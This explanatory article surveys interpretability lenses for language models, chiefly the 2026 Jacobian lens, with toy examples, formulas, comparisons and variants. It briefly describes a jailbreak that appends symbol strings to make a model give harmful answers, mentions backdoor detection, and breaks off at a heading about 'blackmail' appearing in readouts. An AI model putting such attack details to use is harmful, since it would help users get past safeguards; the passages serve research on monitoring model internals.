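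Plausible explanations call for the most caution. Chen and colleagues examined an attack that made the model give harmful answers by adding a string of symbols, including exclamation marks, to the request. The descriptions mentioned urgency and a user in crisis, and the researchers concluded that the model complied for this reason. They based this conclusion only on the descriptions. A model asked to summarise an activation shaped by exclamation marks might well write about urgency, even if urgency played no part in the decision to comply.

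In a separate experiment, they used a single request about petrol bombs to train layer 15 to avoid activations whose descriptions the model judged harmful. The attack's success rate on 388 other requests fell from 89 to 4 per cent. The descriptions were therefore useful as a training signal, but this result doesn't confirm that their details were accurate.

### Training the decoder

A model that hasn't been trained to read inserted activations may misread one because it has never received an activation in that place. Developers can fine-tune the model to read them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats this fine-tuning as a separate family of methods and gives LatentQA as its example.

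Activation oracles, which belong to the same family, are language models trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Each training example pairs an activation with a question whose answer the developers know, often because they know the text that produced the activation. A user can then ask something specific, such as which planet the activations represent, instead of searching a word list for clues.

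But the oracle also learns from training which answers are usual. If most of the training questions about planets were answered "Mars", it could learn to output "Mars" whenever an activation seemed to concern astronomy. A fair test would need activations for which the usual answer is wrong.

In a natural language autoencoder, one model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so it doesn't need questions with known answers. The reconstruction also provides a check that *Patchscopes* and *SelfIE* lack, because a description that carries no information about the activation will lead to a poor match.

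The reward still doesn't require every sentence in the description to be true. If the source text is a children's quiz about Mars and the description calls it a university exam about Mars, the reconstruction may be nearly as good as one from an accurate description. A small component of the activation can also strongly affect the model's output while hardly affecting how closely the reconstruction matches the original, so the description could omit it without lowering the reward much.

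Free-text decoders are also slow for scanning every layer and position of a long text, since each word of a description requires another run of a language model. The linear maps in *Future Lens* take little compute, but each works for only one layer and one distance, and the experiments stopped at four tokens. The maps also learn whatever correlations predict the later text, including ones the model doesn't use. Researchers still lacked a fixed map for each layer that measures causal effects, namely how much a small change in an activation would raise or lower the score of every word in the vocabulary, at the next position or any later one.

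## The Jacobian lens of 2026: measuring what a state disposes the model to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced such a map, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in July 2026. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies a middle layer's activation by a matrix specific to that layer, then applies the model's final readout. Each entry in the matrix is how much, on average, one number in the final states changes when one number in the activation changes slightly. Unlike the tuned lens's matrix, it is not trained to match the model's predictions.

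### Following a small push

Suppose the toy model with the tokens "Mars", "red" and "the" is processing "The colour of the fourth planet from the sun is", and its activation at a middle layer is (0, 2). A researcher adds 0.01 to the first number, lets the remaining layers run, and finds that the final state changes by (0, −0.01). Adding 0.01 to the second number instead changes the final state by (0.01, 0.01). Dividing both changes by 0.01 and writing them as columns gives the Jacobian, which here has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1).

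Multiplying the Jacobian by a small push gives the push's approximate effect on the final state, and W_U converts that into an effect on the logits. A push of 0.01 along the second coordinate raises the logits of "Mars" and "red" by 0.01 each and lowers the logit of "the" by 0.02.

In practice, researchers compute the derivatives without changing the network, using backpropagation, the procedure that finds gradients in training. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the computed derivatives with the effects of actual small changes to the network. They differed by less than one part in a million, so an error in this step probably didn't cause the failed replication.

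A push at one position also reaches later positions through attention. Each position t therefore has a separate Jacobian for every position t' from t onwards:

∂h_(final, t') / ∂h_(l, t)

Here h_(l, t) is the activation at layer l and position t, and h_(final, t') is the final state at position t'. Each of these matrices describes a single text, and the same change to an activation may have a different effect in another text.

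### Averaged Jacobians for single relations

Gurnee and colleagues credit an earlier method that averaged Jacobians over several texts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how GPT-J gets from a subject such as Miles Davis to a related word such as "trumpet". They took the activation s at the last token of the subject's name and approximated the final state o, from which the model predicts the instrument:

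o ≈ βWs + b

W is the average Jacobian over eight examples of the same relation, each preceded by the other seven as demonstrations. The vector b is the average difference between the final state and Ws. The constant β is greater than 1 because the Jacobians underestimated how far the final state moves. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this underestimate to normalisation, which prevents changes of scale from passing through.

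In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer LMs*, Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 47 relations, including the colours of fruits and the locations of landmarks. In 48 per cent of them, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It did poorly on others, such as the chief executives of companies. On their project page, they suggest that there are too many possible names for one state to encode in this simple form.

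The map was much more accurate than two baselines, the logit lens (with W as the identity and no b) and a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. It did badly on the subject's initial embedding, which suggests that it mostly picks out facts that earlier layers have already added to the activation.

Hernandez and colleagues used these maps to build an attribute lens, which applies one relation's map at every layer and position. With the map for capitals, the lens can show a country's capital even when the text doesn't ask for it. But a user has to choose the relation in advance. The maps may also be less specific than their names imply. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* reports that applying each map to the subjects of other relations revealed recurring, coarse properties instead of distinct relations.

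*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the average Jacobian did nearly as well without the constant b on relations between forms of a word. The J-lens has no constant either.

### Averaging over ordinary text

To build the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over general text instead of examples of one relation. They used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from a mixture resembling the text on which language models first train. The matrix for layer l and the resulting lens are

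J_l = average over t, t' ≥ t and passages of ∂h_(final, t') / ∂h_(l, t)

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on a passage and save the activation at every layer and position.
2. Take one coordinate of the final state, add up its values at all positions, and use backpropagation to find how this sum depends on every saved activation.
3. Average the result over the positions of the saved activations. This gives one row of the passage's matrix for every layer at once.
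4. Repeat for the other coordinates, then average the matrices of all passages.

The condition t' ≥ t needs no separate step, because a change at one position can't affect earlier ones.

Step 2 sums the effects on later positions, while the formula averages them. If all passages have the same length and the formula averages over all pairs of positions with t' ≥ t, the results differ only by a constant factor. A passage of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs, and the algorithm's matrix is 64.5 times the average over them. Normalisation removes this factor, so the readout is the same. But the formula could also mean averaging over the later positions for each t, then over t. Positions near the end of a passage, which have few successors, would then count for more, and the readout could differ.

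A second discrepancy is which layer supplies the final state. A comment in the published pseudocode gives the final layer as the default, but for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used in most of the experiments, the default lens measures effects on the output of the penultimate layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting the next-token probabilities.

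Building the lens takes one backward pass per passage for every number in an activation, though a computer can run many of these at once. Applying it takes only one matrix multiplication per layer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, reports that building the lens from four passages for Qwen3.5-397B, a very large model, took about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors.

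If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes that of the logit lens. The GPT-2 post reports making this substitution as another check on the code, and the two outputs matched exactly. Using the logit lens amounts to assuming that every small change passes through the remaining layers unaltered and affects only its own position.

### How "red" becomes "Mars"

In the toy example, the logit lens applies W_U directly to the activation (0, 2) and ranks "red" first. This happens to be the right answer to the colour question, so a reader could easily conclude that the model has already found it.

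The Jacobian in this context has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Multiplying it by (0, 2) gives (2, 2), so "Mars" and "red" both have a logit of 2. Suppose the same activation occurs in a text about the number of Mars's moons, where the later layers suppress colour words. The Jacobian there has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the product is (2, −2), so "Mars" still has a logit of 2 but "red" has −2.

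The average of the two Jacobians has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0):

| Matrix applied to (0, 2) | Result | Mars | red | the | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (logit lens) | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −2 | red |
| Jacobian, question about colour | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | −4 | Mars and red tie |
| Jacobian, question about moons | (2, −2) | 2 | −2 | 0 | Mars |
| Average Jacobian (J-lens) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | −2 | Mars |

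The average matrix is the same rotation that corrected the drift in the earlier tuned-lens example. The activation already represented Mars, but in coordinates that W_U wrongly decoded as "red". In both contexts, the later layers convert this representation into a tendency to say "Mars". They also use it differently to answer the two questions, but the effects of those differences on "red" cancel in the average. Gurnee and colleagues average over contexts to separate a general disposition to say a word from the way the model uses the concept in one context.

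The cancellation in the toy model is exact only because the two contexts are equally common. If three quarters of the texts were about colour, the average would have the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0.5), giving a result of (2, 1), and "red" would come second even in a text about moons. A word that usually accompanies a concept in the averaged passages can therefore appear in the readout without being part of what the model has inferred.

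Each token has a J-lens vector at each layer, which is the token's row in the matrix W_U J_l. In the toy model, the vector for "Mars" is (0, 1) and the vector for "red" is (−1, 0). The inner product of the "Mars" vector with the activation gives the score of 2, so a researcher can follow one concept without ranking the whole vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues also use these vectors to change activations. They use the term "J-space" for the set of points that can be reached by adding a few of these vectors together.

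*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a slightly more exact version for models with RMSNorm. The ranking depends on the inner product of h_l with

d_l(w) = J_lᵀ Γᵀ u_w

where u_w is token w's row of W_U, written as a column, and Γ contains the normalisation's learned scale for each coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues' vectors omit Γ, so a ranking by J-lens vectors can differ slightly from the full readout.

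### Words for a task that the output doesn't mention

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it just counted to five. During the count, the J-lens readouts included "counting", then "halfway" and "done". The last two words appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also ranked near the top. In the last few layers, the next number replaced these words.

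This change with depth is typical. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, they are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, reports a similar result for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. At layer 25 the readout shifted to "legs" and "claws". The logit lens showed tentative continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, and "spider" only after layer 26.

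In the spider example, the answer depends on the concept the model represented. Gurnee and colleagues also tested concepts unrelated to the words the model was writing. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the activation at "ook", a token in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first at several layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared. Other layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "focused". The final layers gave "edly", the next token in the sentence.

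In another version, the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At "ook", the readout moved from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" (3²) and then "seven" (9 − 2), matching the order of the calculation. Neither number occurred in the expression, so the model must have calculated or recalled them.

In a third task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the readout went from "lines" and "length" to "forty", and also included "39", "41", "43", "thirty" and "fifty". The neighbouring numbers suggest that the model had only an approximate count.

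Gurnee and colleagues repeated the three tasks over many trials. For the citrus and arithmetic tasks, a trial counted as positive if the target word ranked first at any layer and position. This criterion is generous because it gives the word many chances to appear, but the rate was about zero without an instruction, so chance can't explain the results. When the models were told to think about the target, a substantial fraction of trials were positive, and the fraction was generally higher for larger models.

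When told to ignore the target, the models showed it less often, but still more often than without any instruction. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the "white bear" effect in psychology, in which people who try to suppress a thought have it more often. "Don't think about" was less effective than "ignore" at suppressing the target. When the model failed to suppress a concept, the readout also included "damn" and words about failure.

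Mentioning a concept raised its rate almost as much as an instruction to focus on it did. Some of the apparent control over citrus fruits may therefore come from the prompt naming them, which would make "orange" more available whatever the instruction. The lower rate under "ignore" is better evidence that the instruction matters, because that prompt also mentions the concept. None of these trials changed an activation, so they show what could be read with the lens during copying, but not whether the model used "nine" to reach "seven".

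### What "disposed to say" means

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the top words in a J-lens readout as those the activation disposes the model to say, on average over contexts. This disposition is an average causal effect, and the model may never say those words. For example, Sonnet 4.5 had almost no chance of writing "orange" in the middle of "crookedly".

The scores are not the probabilities that the model will output each token, because the model never selects a token from the lens's distribution. Normalisation also discards the activation's overall strength, even though a weak activation would have far less influence than a strong one if a later layer added it to something else.

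A high score doesn't guarantee that the activation promotes the word in the current text, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the inner product with a J-lens vector as measuring how strongly the activation "will promote" the token. The matrix is computed from other texts, and the later layers might use the same direction differently after an instruction never to name the planet.

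A further problem is that a derivative describes small changes, while the lens multiplies it by the whole activation. For a function f near some state h_0, the usual approximation is

f(h_0 + δ) ≈ f(h_0) + J δ

where δ is a small push. The J-lens uses J h, as if the whole activation were a small push away from zero, and drops the constant. This can go wrong even with a single number. The function x² has a slope of 6 at x = 3. A push of 0.01 raises the result by about 0.06, as the slope predicts, but multiplying the slope by the whole of x gives 18 instead of 9.

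A commenter on the review points out that if a network has no constant terms and its only non-linear function sets negative numbers to zero, multiplying an input by the network's Jacobian for that input gives the exact output. The commenter extended this to language models, including Qwen 3 14B, by treating certain non-linear parts as fixed when calculating the derivative. But each such matrix is exact only for its own input. The J-lens applies one average Jacobian to every text, so it is fixed but approximate.

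Dropping the constant is easier to justify. If the last layer adds the same vector on every text, as in the earlier example, that vector doesn't depend on the state, so its derivative is zero and the J-lens leaves it out, as the logit lens does. This makes the J-lens worse than the tuned lens at predicting the output, but better at describing what the activation itself contributes.

The review suggests why the J-lens would show the planet and not the colour. A regression predicts what the model will represent at the end from the fact that it now represents Mars, so it picks up everything that later layers usually derive from Mars. The J-lens instead uses a derivative, which measures the effect of representing Mars very slightly more. According to the review, that change is too small for the later layers to process the concept further.

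This can't be the whole reason, because in the toy context about colour, even a tiny push towards Mars raises "red" as much as "Mars". The later layers are already set up to convert one into the other, and only averaging over other contexts removes the effect on "red". In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that a general average still preserves useful facts. They built a J-lens for entities of one type, such as countries, using the neutral prompt "{} is known for", and measured how highly it ranked the model's answers to specific questions. Across 28 relations in the model Olmo-3-7B, these rankings correlated at 0.74 with the accuracy of Hernandez and colleagues' relation-specific maps. The subject's activation thus seems to determine much of what a linear map can extract, whichever relation the map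 is for.

The J-lens also combines effects on the present position with effects on later ones. The review gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model has already retrieved "basketball" and other facts such as "Chicago", even though the next word is unlikely to be either. A J-lens readout there could include "basketball" because the activation will matter at "of", four words later. But the readout would look the same if the model were about to say "basketball" immediately, so the word's rank doesn't show when the model might say it.

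### Where the weight of the average lies

The formula gives equal weight to effects on the next word and on a word a hundred tokens later, but the effects themselves differ greatly in size. A Jacobian with entries ten times larger has ten times the influence on the average. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured these differences in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They defined the energy of a pair of positions as the squared size of its Jacobian:

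E_l(t, t') = ‖∂h_(final, t') / ∂h_(l, t)‖²

A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the energy, and this concentration increased in later layers. These pairs fell into two groups, which Yan and colleagues call short horizons and sparse concepts. In short horizons, t' was equal or close to t, so the activation mainly affected the current prediction or the next few. Sparse concepts involved a few special positions that either influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones. The phrase "now or later" in descriptions of the lens therefore mostly means now or soon, except at these special positions.

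To test whether the low-energy pairs only add noise, they built lenses from selected pairs, all with the same 200 passages. They then counted the cells, each a combination of layer and position, in which a known intermediate concept was among the lens's top ten tokens. The averages over six kinds of task were:

| Pairs used | Cells showing the intermediate concept | Final layers that already predict the next token |
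|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Top 20% by energy | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Top 1% by energy | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| Same position only | 17.07 | 1.00 |
| All except same position | 15.02 | 0.63 |

Keeping the strongest fifth of the pairs helped, which supports the idea that many of the others are noise. But a higher count doesn't show that the filtered lens found more concepts, because the count also rises if one concept stays visible for longer. On two-step questions, the count fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35.

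The last two rows give less support to the proposed division. A lens built from same-position effects alone kept about nine tenths of the cells, although it should rarely show intermediate concepts if those effects only predicted the next token. Removing those effects weakened both abilities. Yan and colleagues accept that the two are more closely linked than the pattern of energy suggested, and describe their work as in progress.

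They also prove a result about what the average represents. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the multidimensional version of the bell curve, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit from the activation to the average future state:

average of J_f(h) = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f is the function from the activation to the average future state, and Cov measures how quantities vary together. The function x³ shows why the distribution matters. If x follows a standard bell curve, the average derivative and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average derivative is 1 but the slope is 0.6.

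This result weakens the contrast between the J-lens and regression, because the two are identical under its assumptions. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rejects the assumption that activations are Gaussian. Transformer activations have heavy tails, with a few values far larger than the rest, like the "rogue dimensions" in Pythia. Yan and colleagues themselves estimate the error that non-Gaussian activations introduce, and a second error from approximating nonlinear functions as linear. Both errors shrink towards the last layers, which may help explain why early readouts are so noisy.

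The proof also treats the future state as a function of only one activation, although that state also depends on the rest of the text. Suppose the final state is h + c, where c comes from another position and always happens to equal h. Regression finds a slope of 2, because the final state rises by two whenever h rises by one. The Jacobian is 1, because changing h directly does not change c. The J-lens can therefore separate the activation's own effect from that of the surrounding text, even if the activations are Gaussian.

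### Which directions survive the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues start from a different objection. An average of many matrices need not resemble any of them, and in four open models the average Jacobian's overall pattern of strengths differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians. They therefore asked which directions in an activation still have a large effect after averaging. For a direction v of length one, the size of the effect is a product of three factors:

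‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect before any cancellation. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is close to 1 if the effect points the same way at every later position, and lower if it changes from word to word. Context coherence, ρ_c, is close to 1 if the effect is the same in different texts.

In the toy model, a push of length one in the direction (0, 1) had the effect (1, 1) in the colour context and (1, −1) in the moons context. Both effects have a length of about 1.41, but their average, (1, 0), has a length of 1. The direction's context coherence is therefore 1 divided by 1.41, or about 0.71. If a direction had exactly opposite effects in the two contexts, its coherence would be zero and the lens would miss it, even if the model relied on it heavily in both.

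To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers to predict tokens generated by three hidden variables. They could adjust how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed and how consistently the tokens represented it, which let them control the theory's three factors more or less separately. When the variables differed in persistence, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. When they differed in speed, the order was right in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results for consistency across contexts were noisier, but the order still matched the prediction.

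Ostrow and colleagues apply this to the copying experiments. An instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits stays relevant throughout the sentence, so its effect may point the same way at every position, and the lens would favour it. Information about grammar changes from word to word, so its effects would partly cancel. If they are right, the lack of grammatical terms in a readout is weak evidence that the model isn't tracking grammar at that moment.

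Their evidence comes only from toy models, and their formula starts the average at the next position, leaving out the present one. In Qwen3-8B, the omitted same-position effects alone preserved most of the readable intermediate concepts. The theory may therefore describe the part of the J-lens that concerns later words better than it describes the whole.

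## How the lenses compare, and the variants that followed

To test whether the J-lens improves on the earlier logit lens and tuned lens, Gurnee and colleagues applied all three to the same activations. They first compared the top word at each layer of Sonnet 4.5 on six prompts, numbering the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. One prompt was a two-step question with Mars as the intermediate concept and "red" as the answer, much like the toy model's question about the fourth planet.

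With the J-lens, the top word changed from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" at lower ranks in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens's trained map picks up early clues about what kind of word the answer will be, then returns the most likely word of that kind. Its training objective allows this shortcut.

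The other prompts followed the same pattern. On a mental arithmetic problem, the J-lens and the logit lens both gave "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers before those. On a protein's amino-acid sequence, the J-lens gave a coherent series of concepts, the logit lens gave mostly noise, and the tuned lens gave the next letter of the sequence. The researchers chose these six prompts to illustrate the faults of the older lenses, so they aren't evidence of how common those faults are.

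### Counting the concepts that each lens recovers

To compare the lenses systematically, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: two-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, poetry, and text with typos. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is a single token and appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers checked the readouts from every layer at one chosen position in each prompt.

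Their measure, pass@k, is the fraction of concepts that appear among a lens's top k words at any layer. They plotted it against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. For example, a lens might rank 40 per cent of the concepts first, 70 per cent in the top 10 and all of them in the top 100. If k runs from 1 to 100 and straight lines join these three points, the lens scores 0.70.

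The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. It was modestly better than the logit lens on two-step questions and associations, and substantially better on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry.

The test puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage because it counts only concepts that differ from the model's output, and the tuned lens is trained to match that output. At the positions chosen for associations and poetry, the next token is a full stop or a line break, so even a perfect tuned lens would rank that token first. Its scores there are weak evidence of how well its training worked. The logit lens is a fairer comparison for the J-lens, since neither learns from the model's predictions.

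Counting a success at any layer also favors a lens that gives readable words at more layers. Such a lens is useful when searching for hidden concepts, but a higher score does not necessarily mean better readouts at any particular layer.

A more serious weakness is that pass@k records successes but not false alarms. A lens that simply returned words associated with the prompt would often include "Mars" for a question about planets, whether or not the model had identified the planet in question. To rule this out, one would need prompts that are just as closely related to Mars but don't require the model to identify it. Intervening on the direction for "Mars" can partly address this doubt by showing whether that direction affects the answer.

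### Which directions change the answer

Gurnee and colleagues used the lenses for two kinds of intervention, ablations and swaps. In the ablations, they removed an activation's component along each lens's vector for the intermediate concept and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens vector caused about twice as much divergence as ablating either other lens's vector. In the swaps, they exchanged the concept for another and counted how often the top answer changed to the one implied by the new concept. Swaps along J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three sizes of Claude.

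The swap result is more convincing than the removal result. A swap succeeds only if the model gives one particular answer, whereas any change in the output raises the KL divergence used to measure removal. Since a J-lens vector is calculated from downstream effects, removing it may well change the output whichever word it belongs to.

*MicroLens* (2026) found that whether the logit-lens or the J-lens direction works better depends on the intervention. The first intervention added a chosen answer's direction to the activation at the last token, to make the model give that answer. In a task on capital cities, the logit-lens direction succeeded on 90 per cent of 79 items from layer 7, and the J-lens direction did so only from layer 28. In every task, the logit-lens direction succeeded on all items at its best layer, while the J-lens direction succeeded on at most 7 per cent at that same layer.

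The study swapped facts more successfully with the J-lens direction than with the logit-lens direction. At layers where the J-lens swap worked, the logit-lens swap succeeded on only 2 per cent of items in one task and 16 per cent in another. Random edits of the same size succeeded on at most 1 per cent.

*MicroLens* attributes the first result to the running sum. The final readout reads a word along its logit-lens direction, and residual addition carries that direction from the last token to the output almost unchanged. The J-lens direction is meant for later computation, and little of that remains at the last token of a simple question.

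This is a little surprising, because a J-lens vector is by construction the direction in which a small push raises a word's score fastest, on average over texts and positions. But the experiment used pushes at a single position that were large enough to change the answer. The average effect of small pushes seems to be a poor guide to the effect of a large push at one position.

### The worst predictor of the next word

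The order of the lenses reversed when Gurnee and colleagues measured how well each one predicted the model's own next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence than the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network.

They regard the J-lens's poor predictions of the output as a feature. At a layer where the J-lens ranks "Mars" first, a lens that matched the output would have to rank "red" first instead. But the poor predictions are a defect for anyone who wants to stop a model early or find the layer at which its prediction settles. They are also not evidence for the J-lens, since a lens that returned random words would predict badly too. That evidence has to come from the intermediate concepts and the swaps.

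Comparing the lenses with one another helps to explain their behaviour. In the first third of the layers, no two lenses agreed on the top word. Yet the tuned lens's vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's, and the two lenses gave almost the same readouts once the researchers removed the constant b_l. At these depths, the tuned lens therefore predicts better only because it adds the same vector to every activation. This improves its guess about text in general but takes nothing more from the activation itself. (Belrose and colleagues' translators start as the identity. If the ones for Claude did too, the training may simply have found little reason to change the matrix.)

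Between layers 38 and 58, the angle between the J-lens and logit lens vectors fell from nearly 90 degrees to about 45 (a cosine of about 0.7). The two lenses' top words still seldom agreed, and this was the range where the J-lens most often found concepts that the logit lens missed. The J-lens and logit lens converged between layers 62 and 92, while the tuned lens continued to give the eventual output. In the last few layers, all three gave the next token.

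### How much the recipe matters

The J-lens needs little data. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests it already beat both older lenses with ten passages, and increasing the number to a thousand brought only modest gains. They also tried several changes to the calculation:

- **Frozen attention.** A small change to an activation can alter both what an attention head moves and where the head attends. This version holds the attention weights fixed and counts only changes in what moves.
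- **Present only.** This version keeps only an activation's effect on the final state at its own position.
- **Future only.** This version keeps only the effects on later positions.
- **Median.** This version takes the median of each matrix entry across passages instead of the mean, so that a few extreme passages count for less.

The results were fairly consistent. Measuring effects on the penultimate layer and taking the mean worked slightly better for finding intermediate concepts. Freezing attention could increase the effect of ablations. Leaving out the first few tokens of each passage, or positions before punctuation, made no meaningful difference.

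According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), however, the published code skips the first 16 tokens of each passage, where activations have unusual statistics because many attention heads attend to those positions by default.

The choice of positions mattered more in Qwen3-8B. Yan and colleagues used the same six kinds of prompt, and their average counts of cells that show an intermediate concept hide large differences between the kinds:

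| Prompt set | All effects | Present only | Future only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 16.58 | 13.28 | 16.75 |
| Associations | 4.70 | 4.72 | 4.20 |
| Multilingual | 40.07 | 33.61 | 30.44 |
| Order of operations | 12.82 | 12.75 | 6.24 |
| Poetry | 19.54 | 18.84 | 16.91 |
| Typing errors | 14.40 | 16.11 | 10.78 |

On two-step questions, the future-only lens did as well as the full lens. On order-of-operations problems, it found about half as much as the full lens, while the present-only lens found almost as much. Researchers who each tested only one kind of problem could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether effects on later positions matter. Yan and colleagues did not run the logit or tuned lens on these prompts, so their work doesn't show whether the J-lens also outperforms those lenses on Qwen.

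### Changing how the effects travel backwards

All these versions use ordinary derivatives. Calculating an early layer's Jacobian requires backpropagating through nearly the whole network, and Blank and colleagues argue in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (2026) that errors probably build up along the way. Their R-lens replaces some derivatives with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among the inputs that produced it.

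*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* describes three rules, the first of which concerns normalisation. Suppose a normalisation step divides the activation (3, 4) by its length, 5, and returns (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the activation would not change the result, so the derivative in the activation's direction is zero. Multiplying the Jacobian by the whole activation, as the J-lens does, gives (0, 0), as if the activation had contributed nothing. The R-lens treats the 5 as a constant and recovers (0.6, 0.8).

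The second rule, the half rule, applies where a feed-forward block multiplies two numbers that both depend on the activation. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the output is 6. The derivative with respect to each number is the other number, so multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. The half rule halves both terms, which brings the total back to 6. It also fixes the earlier example of x² at x = 3, where slope times input gave 18 instead of 9. The third rule, the identity rule, replaces the slope of a non-linear function with the ratio of its output to its input.

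The rules change only the backward calculation, not the model's activations or its readout. At each layer, one fixed matrix converts every J-lens vector into the corresponding R-lens vector, provided that the original map loses no information. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* points out that the two lenses may still rank words differently.

With this correction, an R-lens coefficient no longer measures the effect of a small change. For example, increasing x from 3 to 3.01 raises x² by about 0.06, but the half rule implies 0.03. The R-lens is better described as estimating how much of the output an activation accounts for. Experiments are needed to determine whether this yields directions with larger effects on the model. The collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* makes them easier by providing matching J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models.

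The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey adopts the same kind of backward pass and also changes the averaging. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe its construction. A standard algorithm first sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters. The Jacobians are then averaged within each cluster, which gives eight matrices J_1 to J_8, and the lens is a weighted sum of them:

J⁺⁺ = w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + … + w_8 J_8

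The weights come from practice questions with a known intermediate step, such as "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", where the step is identifying the heart. A cluster whose matrix gives incoherent readouts gets a small or negative weight. The final lens is still one matrix per layer, so using it takes no more compute than using the J-lens.

Unlike the J-lens, the J++-lens was therefore trained on examples of what researchers hope to find. Its eight weights per layer limit how much it can memorise, but a test on similar questions would still overstate its performance. Petrowitsch and colleagues provide a more informative test on an independent task, backdoor detection. When decoding changes in a model's weights, the J++-lens ranked the target words higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings.

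### Results on smaller models

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so they have had to test the J-lens on open models. The tutorial *The Jacobian lens* tested it on a 0.8-billion-parameter model with the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). Around layer 16, the J-lens ranked the English words "season" and "summer" near the top, while the logit lens ranked them around 1,000 or lower. Both words translate words in the prompt, so the example is more like the English readouts in Llama-2 than the discovery of a missing reasoning step. The tutorial includes no interventions, and it leaves open whether such a small model has hidden content as rich as Claude's.

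*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result. GPT-2 is small and old, and the logit lens first worked well on it, so the J-lens may have had little to correct there. Testing that explanation would require comparing several models of similar size. Until then, the failure is a reason not to assume that the J-lens's advantage in Claude holds for every transformer.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, used the J-lens to try to detect uncertainty in three open reasoning models. No single word captures uncertainty, so for each of four kinds of uncertainty, including ambiguity and conflicting evidence, they collected words that express doubt and words that express certainty. They converted the words into directions with the J-lens, averaged each group, and subtracted the certain average from the uncertain one.

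As a preliminary check, they took pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty without naming it, and decoded the difference between the activations. Ambiguous prompts gave "ambiguous", conflicting evidence gave "controversial", and missing information gave "cannot" and "unable". Adding these directions to activations could make a model's answers hesitant even on simple questions. On four benchmarks, the resulting score predicted wrong answers better than established methods did. But the score multiplies the lens's signal by the average uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, so the lens accounts for only part of that result.

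### "Blackmail" appears as "black"

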